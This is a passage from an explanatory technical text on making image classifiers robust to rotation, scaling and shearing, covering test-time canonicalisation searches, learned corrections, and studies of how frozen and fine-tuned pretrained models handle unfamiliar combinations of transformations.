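Correcting the angle first lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the search keeps the original angle. It then corrects the size, which raises the score to 4, and stops without trying the combination that scores 9. Keeping several angles for the next round would help. If the search keeps three candidates after each round, it evaluates 12 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 25 = 102 candidates.

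The factors also interact in the geometry. If the shift came last, undoing the rotation first gives

$$R^{-1}(sRx + t) = sx + R^{-1}t.$$

The rotation is gone, but the shift now points in another direction. A search over shifts along both axes can still remove it, as long as its steps are fine enough. Shears, which slant a digit by sliding each row sideways in proportion to its height, cause more trouble. If a digit was rotated by 90 degrees and then sheared horizontally, undoing the rotation first leaves a vertical shear:

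$$R^{-1}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & k \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}R = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -k & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

A search with only horizontal shears left to try cannot undo this transformation. Schmidt and Stober (2024) prove in *Tilt your Head* that a search can safely undo a transformation before undoing those applied after it if they all belong to a group in which order does not matter.

### Inverse Transformation Search

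Schmidt and Stober's own method, Inverse Transformation Search, needs no training beyond that of the classifier. Its familiarity score starts from the classifier's *logits* $\ell_y$, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities:

$$c = \log \sum_y e^{\ell_y}.$$

Logits of (8, 7, 6) and (2, 1, 0) give identical probabilities, but $c$ is 8.41 for the first and 2.41 for the second. So $c$ reflects the overall size of the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

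This score has faults of its own. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Schmidt and Stober found that confidence rose again for pictures turned by 90 degrees. It also rose for pictures enlarged or shrunk until they became blocky or disappeared. They therefore look for a peak instead of a high value, and compare each candidate with its two neighbours on the list:

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} - c_{i+1}.$$

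Suppose five scales in order have the scores 8, 7, 5, 7.5 and 5. The highest score, 8, is at the end of the range, so the method fills in its missing neighbour with a copy of the 8. This gives a peak value of 16 − 8 − 7 = 1. The fourth scale has the highest peak value, 15 − 5 − 5 = 5, so the method chooses it. To reduce noise, Schmidt and Stober also smooth the scores along the list and average each one over 50 runs in which random parts of the network are switched off.

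The search then goes as follows:

1. Turn the image to 17 evenly spaced angles and score each version. An odd number ensures that the list includes the original image.
2. Keep the best few versions, at most one for each predicted class. Without this limit, slight variants of a single wrong reading could take every place.
3. Try 17 scales on each of these, and again keep the best few.
4. Do the same with 17 shears, and return the class of the best version.

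If the search keeps three versions at each step, it scores 17 + 51 + 51 = 119 candidates, compared with 4,913 for the full grid. Each candidate takes 50 runs, so if every run goes through the whole network, one image still needs 5,950 full runs.

Schmidt and Stober tested the method on small convolutional networks trained on untransformed images. The test images had random rotations through the full circle, with moderate scaling and shearing but no shifts. Accuracy on MNIST digits rose from 50.2 to 88.9 per cent, and to 89.8 per cent when the search went through rotation and scaling a second time. This longer search raised accuracy on traffic signs from 32.0 to 67.1 per cent. Accuracy on clothing images rose much less, from 25.9 to 38.5 per cent at best. MNIST accuracy after correction had a standard deviation of about 14 points over 25 random draws of the transformations, so some transformations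 were far harder to correct than others.

The evidence for single transformations comes from SI-Score, a collection of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The table gives accuracy before and after correction. The rotation figures for the vision transformer ViT-B16 come from *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the method's successor.

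| Network | Rotated objects | Resized objects | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 | 38.8 → 49.0% | 54.9 → 55.1% | 33.3 → 29.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 25.1 → 34.4% | 35.7 → 36.9% | 15.7 → 11.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 42.4 → 54.7% | 53.2 → 56.4% | 32.1 → 31.6% |

The search clearly helped with rotation, barely helped with size, and did some harm with position. Schmidt and Stober suggest that ImageNet photographs already vary so much in size and position that the networks need little help with either. This is plausible for size but doesn't fit the position results well, since all three networks were least accurate on moved objects even without the search.

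Their other explanation fits better. A search that can shift and enlarge the picture may zoom in on the wrong thing. In one example, a slice of pizza lies in front of a lakeside. With the leading candidate, the picture was classified as a lakeside. With the second, the classification changed from pizza to drilling platform.

A larger search did not always help either. On rotated and scaled digits, the gain peaked at about three kept versions and 16 candidates per step, and increasing either number reduced it. Each extra candidate is another chance to select a wrong pose.

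### Scoring candidates by their distance from training images

Lindner and colleagues treat the choice of score as *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of flagging images unlike those in the training set, so any detector's score can guide the search. They compared about twenty scores and nine search methods, and the best scores measured distance.

The program stores the network's internal features for the training images. A candidate's nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from its features to the closest few stored ones. One variant counts only training images of the class that the network predicts for the candidate.

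The cleanest comparison used a ResNet-50 on the rotated SI-Score objects. The search tried 17 evenly spaced angles, so the choice of search method could make little difference.

| Method | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| No correction | 48.0% |
| Search with a score from the logits | 48.3% |
| Average of the predictions at 16 angles | 54.9% |
| Search with nearest neighbours of the predicted class | 60.7% |

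The choice of score alone made a 12-point difference. Averaging predictions, shown in the third row, is a useful check because it requires no score. On ViT-B16, it reached 49.5 per cent, slightly above the 49.0 per cent of Inverse Transformation Search.

Lindner and colleagues also compared the search methods, giving each the equivalent of 60 runs of the network per image. On MNIST and EMNIST, a similar dataset that includes letters, randomly sampling all factors together beat searching one factor at a time by 5.2 points on one and 6.8 on the other, as expected if the factors interact. Improving the best samples with a few gradient steps added another 2.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. A typical search sampled 46 corrections and took three gradient steps from each of the best two. Each gradient step counts as two runs, so the total was 58. On a dataset of sketches, however, searching one factor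 at a time worked better.

On both sets of characters, one refined version of the one-factor search found candidates with considerably better scores than random sampling did, but it classified fewer images correctly (by 0.4 and 4.0 points). The search can find the most familiar image and still end in the wrong pose.

The next table compares the full method with two alternatives that require training on transformed images. Each cell gives accuracy on untransformed images, then on images with random rotation, scaling and shearing.

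| Dataset | Classifier trained on transformed images | Search with a score learned from transformed images | Search with a distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 98.7% | 98.6 / 98.1% | 95.1 / 89.8% |
| EMNIST | 83.2 / 82.1% | 76.7 / 75.6% | 64.4 / 56.1% |
| Sketches | 42.4 / 40.7% | 35.0 / 31.2% | 34.0 / 28.1% |

On transformed images, the distance score did better than every other method that needs no extra training. Both alternatives in the table still beat it, and ordinary augmentation did so by 9 to 26 points. Canonicalisation is therefore mainly useful to someone who cannot retrain the classifier.

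The method also uses more information about the test than "zero-shot" might suggest. Lindner and colleagues searched the same ranges of transformations they had used to create the test images. They chose the score's settings on validation images transformed in the same way, after finding that the settings that best detected unfamiliar images were not the best for correcting them.

The search needs a moderate amount of computation for small images. With a logit-based score, the 60-run search took 0.89 milliseconds per MNIST digit on a desktop graphics card. At that rate, the full grid of 1,500 candidates would take about 22 milliseconds. A nearest-neighbour score took about a quarter longer, and its stored features raised the model's memory use from 19 to 230 megabytes.

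### Networks that learn the correction

A *spatial transformer network* avoids the search by using a small network to predict the correction from the image in one pass. The small network needs to train on transformed images to be of much use. When Schmidt and Stober trained a spatial transformer network on untransformed digits, it scored 49.8 per cent on transformed ones, about the same as the classifier alone.

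Training on single transformations might not be enough either. In a cross split, the correcting network would learn from tilted digits and from small digits, but its training would not determine its output for a digit that is both. Placing it in front of the classifier could move the problem from one network to the other. The learned score in the table above has the same risk, because it comes from a network trained on randomly transformed images to predict whether the classifier will be right.

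An *affine autoencoder* needs only untransformed images for training. It learns to compress and redraw them. At test time, the program adjusts an affine correction until the network can redraw the corrected image well. The redrawing error serves as the familiarity score, so the program can settle on a wrong pose if that pose is easy to redraw.

Other methods use a score or a correction learned separately from the classifier. FoCal, which Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, chooses the candidate that large pretrained models rate as most likely. *RECON* learns its correction without class labels. Such a method may turn every 7 to the same arbitrary angle, say 70 degrees, which doesn't help a classifier trained on upright digits. *RECON* therefore adds a further correction to match the poses common in the training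 data. On MNIST digits it was competitive with EquiAdapt, which needs class labels to learn its correction, and on clothing it did better.

*Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, Esteves and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that predicts a distribution of transformations for each image. The system applies several transformations drawn from this distribution and averages the classifier's predictions. Training rewards a wide distribution but penalises transformations that lead to wrong answers. The learned rotations covered nearly the full circle for the digits 0, 1 and 5, but only about 90 degrees in either direction for 6 and 9.

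This method trains the classifier on the transformed images it generates. With a cross split, it could shrink a tilted training digit and so add a held-out combination to the training set. An experimenter would have to limit the transformations it uses or give up the claim that the combination was new.

A single prediction did not work for poses outside the training range, so Singhal, Esteves and colleagues correct the pose in steps. The system applies part of the average predicted transformation, predicts again from the result, and repeats. If each step removed half of the remaining tilt, a digit at 40 degrees would go to 20, then 10, then 5. They tested this with a network trained only on rotated pictures from a toy dataset of two cartoon images. It still aligned MNIST digits with added rotations of up to 45 degrees for the classes 0, 1, 3, 8 and 9. It failed for classes such as 4 and 6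 because the steps could stop at more than one pose.

### When the most familiar pose is wrong

An upside-down 6 looks like an upright 9, and both versions are equally familiar to the classifier, so the search may lead to either answer. Canonicalisation can even make a classifier misread an upright 6 that it would otherwise recognise easily, because a search over the full circle includes the half turn, and the resulting 9 may score slightly better. Schmidt and Stober left the 9s out of their MNIST tests for this reason. Restricting the search helps if the real range of rotations is known. On the 64-cell grid, no digit is rotated by more than 45 degrees, so the search can exclude the half turn.

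Some objects, such as scissors on a table, have no normal pose. The angle to which the image is rotated hardly matters if the classifier handles scissors at every angle. Otherwise, an angle may score as familiar only because the scissors resemble something else in that position.

A search that runs on every image also lowers accuracy on images that needed no correction. On untransformed MNIST digits, the distance-score method reached 95.1 per cent, whereas the classifier trained with augmentation reached 99.2. If canonicalisation raised accuracy by 40 points on transformed images and lowered it by 4 points on the rest, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than one image in eleven were transformed.

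Lindner and colleagues use two checks to preserve most of the accuracy on untransformed images, though some transformed images then go uncorrected. The program starts a search only if the original image scores as unfamiliar, and accepts the result only if it scores as more familiar than the original. Their experiments also suggest a simpler approach, which uses the first check to send unfamiliar images to a second classifier trained on transformed ones. On EMNIST, this worked better than canonicalisation with the learned score and a threshold.

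No search can recover parts of a digit that the frame cut off or detail lost when the digit shrank. Enlarging the digit again only fills the extra pixels with interpolated values.

An experimenter who knows the true transformation can measure this loss by undoing the transformation directly. Suppose a classifier scores 97 per cent on untransformed digits, 93 per cent after the true correction and 84 per cent after the search. Then lost detail and resampling account for 4 points of the drop, and the search accounts for the other 9. The score after the true correction is not a strict upper limit, though, because a classifier may do better when the pose is slightly wrong. Lindner and colleagues, using a score computed from the logits, got higher accuracy on MNIST when they searched narrower ranges of scale and shear than when they searched ranges containing the exact inverse.

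### Is the classifier now invariant?

Canonicalisation can make a system invariant even if its classifier is not. If $h$ returns the same canonical form for every version of an image, then

$$f(h(g \cdot x)) = f(h(x))$$

for any classifier $f$, including one that recognizes only upright digits.

A search can only partly undo the transformation. If it tries 12 angles spaced 30 degrees apart, turning the digit by 30 degrees produces the same 12 candidates in a different order, so the system gives the same answer, apart from ties and resampling errors. But turning the digit by 10 degrees produces 12 different candidates, and the answer can change. Scales and shifts do not wrap around like angles, so a digit smaller than the search allows for remains too small.

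Singhal, Esteves and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two sources of stability. When an image undergoes a transformation $\Delta T$, the probability their system assigns to a class changes by at most

$$2(M - m)\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

Here $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest probabilities the classifier assigns to that class over the transformations considered. $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how far the predicted distribution of corrections is from the one that would exactly compensate for $\Delta T$. If the compensation is perfect, $\mathrm{TV}$ is zero and the answer stays the same, no matter how much the classifier's own output varies with pose.

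A search would have less to correct on a cross split than in the tests above, where the classifiers trained only on untransformed images. For a small, tilted digit, it would need to undo only the shrinking or the tilt, because training includes both full-size tilted digits and small upright ones. Neither Schmidt and Stober nor Lindner and colleagues ran this test. A high score would show that the search can turn held-out combinations into familiar ones within the range it covers, but the classifier might still fail on all of them without the search. The test should therefore measure accuracy both with and without the search. On rotated objects, the ResNet-50 scored 60.7 per cent with the search and 48.0 per cent without it.

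## Do large pretrained models still lose accuracy?

Most image classifiers in use today start from a *pretrained* model, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. These models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of rotation, scaling and translation. Whether pretraining helps is less clear, because one of the two main studies found that pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch, and the other found that they mostly did worse.

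### What "held out" means after pretraining

An experimenter can leave small, tilted 7s out of her own training set, but a model's pretraining data may already contain thousands of them, on price tags and street signs. Searching that data would do little to show which combinations of rotation, size and position it includes. Uselis and colleagues looked at which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that most pairs never do, so even a collection this large has large gaps. One of their examples of a rare or missing pair is "melted apple". But a caption such as "a wooden chair" doesn't record that the chair leans by 30 degrees and fills a fifth of the frame, so nobody can use captions to count the images with each combination of rotation, size and position. Random cropping during pretraining also produces sizes and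 positions that no stored photograph has.

A held-out cell is therefore new only to the part of the system that the experimenter trains. The cleanest test keeps that part small:

1. Freeze the pretrained model, so that its weights no longer change, and record its features for every image.
2. Train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the features from the chosen training cells.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the held-out cells.
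4. Train a second probe on all cells and measure it on the same held-out cells.

The second probe serves as the reference model. Suppose the first probe scores 80 per cent on the held-out cells and the second scores 95. The features then contain the needed information, and the first probe lost 15 points because it didn't learn from its training cells how to use that information on the held-out ones. If both score 80, adding the missing combinations to the training data doesn't help, and the features or the probe are too weak for the task.

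A high score from the first probe is harder to interpret, because the model may represent angle and size separately or may simply have seen similar objects in that pose. Newly invented shapes reduce this ambiguity a little. Uselis and colleagues drew the FSprites shapes by joining 5 to 15 points, so a model pretrained before then can't have seen those exact shapes. It may still have learned from other outlines how tilting changes an outline, which is arguably the general rule one hopes to find.

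### Frozen models on unfamiliar pairs

Uselis and colleagues tested four frozen models. One is a ResNet-50 trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. DINO has the same architecture but was trained without labels. The other two, DINOv2 and CLIP, are large vision transformers. DINOv2 was also trained without labels, while CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions.

The table gives accuracy on unseen FSprites pairs, averaged over the two factors, for a probe with two hidden layers. In the last column, each value appeared in training with 13 of the 14 values it could be paired with.

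| Frozen model | 25% of pairs seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Every model gained 20 to 27 points as the probe was trained on more pairs, so much of the loss at low coverage must come from missing combinations rather than from information missing in the features. The cause of the remaining loss is unclear because Uselis and colleagues report no probe trained on all pairs. CLIP's remaining 16-point loss could arise because the test combinations are new, or because its features don't clearly separate some of these shapes, however many pairs the probe is trained on. The scores are also upper estimates, because the test cells were used to help choose the checkpoint.

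The benefit of pretraining varies a lot in this table. At the highest coverage, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored about 80 per cent, and pretraining on ImageNet labels added only 2 points. With a purely linear probe, the pretrained model scored 79 per cent, no better than training from scratch.

This seems at odds with the paper's statement that all pretrained models consistently beat the network trained from scratch. That statement rests on a graph that divides each model's accuracies by its own maximum, then averages over datasets. A model whose accuracy rises from 40 to 80 per cent would have the same curve as one whose accuracy rises from 50 to 100. The graph is reasonable for seeing how soon each model approaches its own best score, but it doesn't reliably show which model is more accurate.

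The gap between the two ResNet-50s is more informative because their architecture is the same. It may arise because training a network to name objects makes it discard details such as tilt more than training without labels does. If the second FSprites factor is orientation (the paper describes it as both orientation and colour), a low score may partly reflect an invariance that would be useful in an ordinary classifier.

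A larger, more flexible probe was not always more accurate. With a quarter of the pairs, the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 59 per cent with a linear probe and 55 per cent with the larger probe. At 93 per cent coverage, the larger probe scored higher for all four models, by as much as 12 points for DINO. Perhaps the larger probe memorizes individual pairs when it is trained on few of them, and needs more variety before its flexibility improves accuracy.

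### Do size and angle add up in pretrained features?

Uselis and colleagues ran a stricter test based on their theorem about additive representations. They paired each value with only two others, averaged the features in each training cell, and solved for one vector per value. They classified new images by comparing the images' features with these vectors. If the features were perfectly additive and met the theorem's other conditions, this method would classify every image correctly.

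No model managed that, though on every dataset the best model passed 90 per cent for at least one factor. CLIP or DINOv2 reached this level for factors including colour, digit, background and orientation. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On MPI3D, all the models recognized colour almost perfectly in unfamiliar pairings but were less accurate on shape.

The orientation result comes from dSprites, where the two factors were the size and angle of a heart. This is the closest the study comes to testing combined transformations, and the result is encouraging because a probe could identify the angle in combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training. But the six angles were spread over the full circle, about 55 degrees apart, which makes them fairly easy to distinguish. The dataset also contained only hearts, so the experiment did not test object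 classification.

### Fine-tuned models often do worse

Camposampiero and colleagues did not freeze their pretrained models. They *fine-tuned* them, which means that they continued training on the new images with the ImageNet weights as a starting point. In their pair-wise tests, two large ResNets gave these accuracies on the unseen pairs:

| Dataset | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained | ResNet-152, from scratch | ResNet-152, pretrained |
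|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 59.7% | 26.3% | 55.9% | 28.9% |
| I-RAVEN | 47.4% | 16.4% | 44.0% | 9.2% |
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 16.4% | 34.9% | 18.3% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 68.5% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| dSprites | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% |

Pretraining cut accuracy by roughly half or more on the first three datasets and made almost no difference on Shapes3D. The 17.8 per cent on dSprites has a standard error of 11.6 points, so it is weak evidence. The corner-split tests showed broadly the same pattern.

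On I-RAVEN and MPI3D, all four networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs, so the difference appears only when the pairs are new. On Cars3D, part of the difference comes from overfitting during fine-tuning, which reduced accuracy even on familiar pairs. The pretrained ResNet-101 scored 98.9 per cent on its training images but only 82.5 per cent on new images of familiar pairs, compared with 95.7 per cent for the network trained from scratch.

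A third pretrained network, DenseNet-121, did not learn the task. Its accuracy on its own training images ranged from 49 to 79 per cent across the five datasets, so its results should not count as evidence about unseen combinations. The same pretrained network fitted dSprites perfectly in a separate corner-split experiment, so pretraining doesn't always prevent it from learning. The training settings in the pair-wise tests probably didn't suit it.

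### Why do the two studies disagree?

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Uselis and colleagues | Camposampiero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
| Pretraining | ImageNet labels, DINO, DINOv2, CLIP | ImageNet labels |
| Baseline | ResNet-50 from scratch | The same architecture from scratch |
| Missing pairs | Spread along a band | Grouped in one corner |
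| Score | Average over both factors | Both factors right |
| Checkpoint chosen on | Test pairs | Familiar pairs |

The factors in the last three rows affect both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. A harder split, for example, lowers both scores, so it can more easily change the size of the difference than its direction. The factors in the first three rows are more likely to explain a change in direction.

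I'd examine fine-tuning first, because it lets a model change its features to store the training pairs, which a frozen model can't do. In the VGG16 experiments, later training on complex pictures in one position erased an invariance the network had already learned. Fine-tuning on a restricted set of combinations could do similar damage, though Camposampiero and colleagues did not compare the features before and after.

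Small images may have made this worse. Most images were reduced to 64 pixels on a side, whereas ImageNet models usually train on images of 224 pixels. A ResNet shrinks the picture by a factor of 32, so its last layer then has 2 × 2 positions instead of the usual 7 × 7. Pretrained filters also have to adapt to objects drawn with far fewer pixels than in their original training images. A network trained from scratch on the same small images doesn't need to make this adjustment.

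The type of pretraining matters too. The disagreement is smaller for models trained on ImageNet labels, where Uselis and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points on FSprites at high coverage. Their larger gains on that dataset came from models trained without labels, which Camposampiero and colleagues did not include. DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in architecture from the ResNet-50 baseline, so pretraining may not explain all of the gains.

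Neither study isolates any of these causes. A direct comparison would use a single split to test a frozen pretrained model, the same model fine-tuned, and the same architecture trained from scratch. If the frozen model did well and the fine-tuned one did badly, the loss in accuracy would come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### Pretrained classifiers on rotated photographs

A more direct way to test a pretrained classifier is to rotate ordinary photographs and check whether it still classifies them correctly. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this with three models on ImageNet in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*. They drew each angle at random from a range centered on upright, and tested two such ranges. The last column shows the average accuracy for angles between 30 and 60 degrees, which can be calculated from the averages for the two ranges.

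| Model | Unrotated | Up to 30° | Up to 60° | Between 30° and 60° (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.7% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-Base | 84.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 75.1% | 70.7% | 66.3% |

Averages over a wide range of rotations understate how much accuracy the models lose at larger angles, because many of the angles are small. ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, loses 9 points over the full range but nearly 14 at the larger angles, where DINOv2 loses about 6. If the models were fine-tuned on rotated photographs, models without that fine-tuning would probably lose more. Some of the loss may also come from rotation cutting off the corners of the images.

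Which model loses less accuracy under rotation depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 2.3 points and that of DINOv2 by 5.5. On ImageNet, the same range lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 4.4 points and that of DINOv2 by 1.5. Robustness to rotation therefore depends on the images and the training that follows pretraining, as well as on the model.

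Rahman and colleagues also changed the models to make them more stable. A small rotation by an angle $t$ changes an image $x$ to roughly $x + tAx$, where the matrix $A$ describes how each pixel's brightness begins to change as the picture turns. If a layer computes the weighted sum $w^\top x$, its output changes by about

$$t\,w^\top A x.$$

Their method removes the components of $w$ that make this change large. A smaller cut-off $b$ removes more, which makes the layer more stable but gives it less freedom to fit the data. For rotation in the plane, they prove that the relative change in such a layer is at most $\pi b + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ accounts for the error of the small-angle approximation. That error may not be small for a large rotation, and the proof covers only one layer at a time.

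With rotations of up to 60 degrees, the modified ViT-B/16 scored 77.6 per cent, compared with 72.7 for the original, and its accuracy on unrotated photographs rose slightly. DINOv2 gained 2.4 points and ResNet-50 only 0.6. Rahman and colleagues also tried canonicalisation, which uses a network to estimate the rotation and then corrects it. With this method, ViT-B/16's accuracy stayed close to 76 per cent for every range of angles. That was higher than the original model's accuracy for rotations of up to 60 degrees, but 3 points lower for rotations of up to 15.

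### Combined transformations and current models

None of these three studies tests whether a pretrained model can name objects under held-out combinations of rotation, scaling and translation. Rahman and colleagues varied only rotation in their photographs. Uselis and colleagues combined size with angle, but asked for the size and angle of a single shape rather than an object's name. Camposampiero and colleagues did not include rotation in the picture plane among the factors they combined.

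The missing experiment would take fairly little compute with a frozen model. An experimenter could draw several asymmetric shapes in all 64 cells of the grid used earlier, run each image through the model once, and store the features. Each split would then need only a new probe to classify the shape, so testing all eight versions of the corner split with c = 1 would take little more compute than testing one.

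Results for frozen encoders are also weak evidence about *vision-language models*, which answer questions about a picture in words. CLIP was trained with captions, but Uselis and colleagues used only its image features and trained their own classifier on them. CLIP also dates from 2021. A current assistant passes image features to a language model, which may use them better or worse than a probe does. Many companies don't release the weights or features that a probe would need.

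For a closed model, an experimenter can at least measure whether transformations do more harm together than separately. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on untransformed images, $A_R$ on rotated ones, $A_S$ on shrunken ones, and $A_{RS}$ on images with both changes. If the two losses simply added up, the last figure would be $A_R + A_S - A_0$, so the extra loss is

$$(A_R + A_S - A_0) - A_{RS}.$$

If a model scores 90 per cent on unaltered pictures, 85 and 80 per cent when each of two changes is made alone, and 60 per cent when both are made, the separate losses of 5 and 10 points add up to an expected score of 75 per cent, and the extra loss is 15 points. This doesn't show that the combination was new to the model, because its pretraining data are unknown. Small, tilted pictures may also be harder to classify even for a model that has seen similar ones. Testing people on the same task with the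 same pictures would give some idea of that difficulty, although there is no record of what images they have seen before either.
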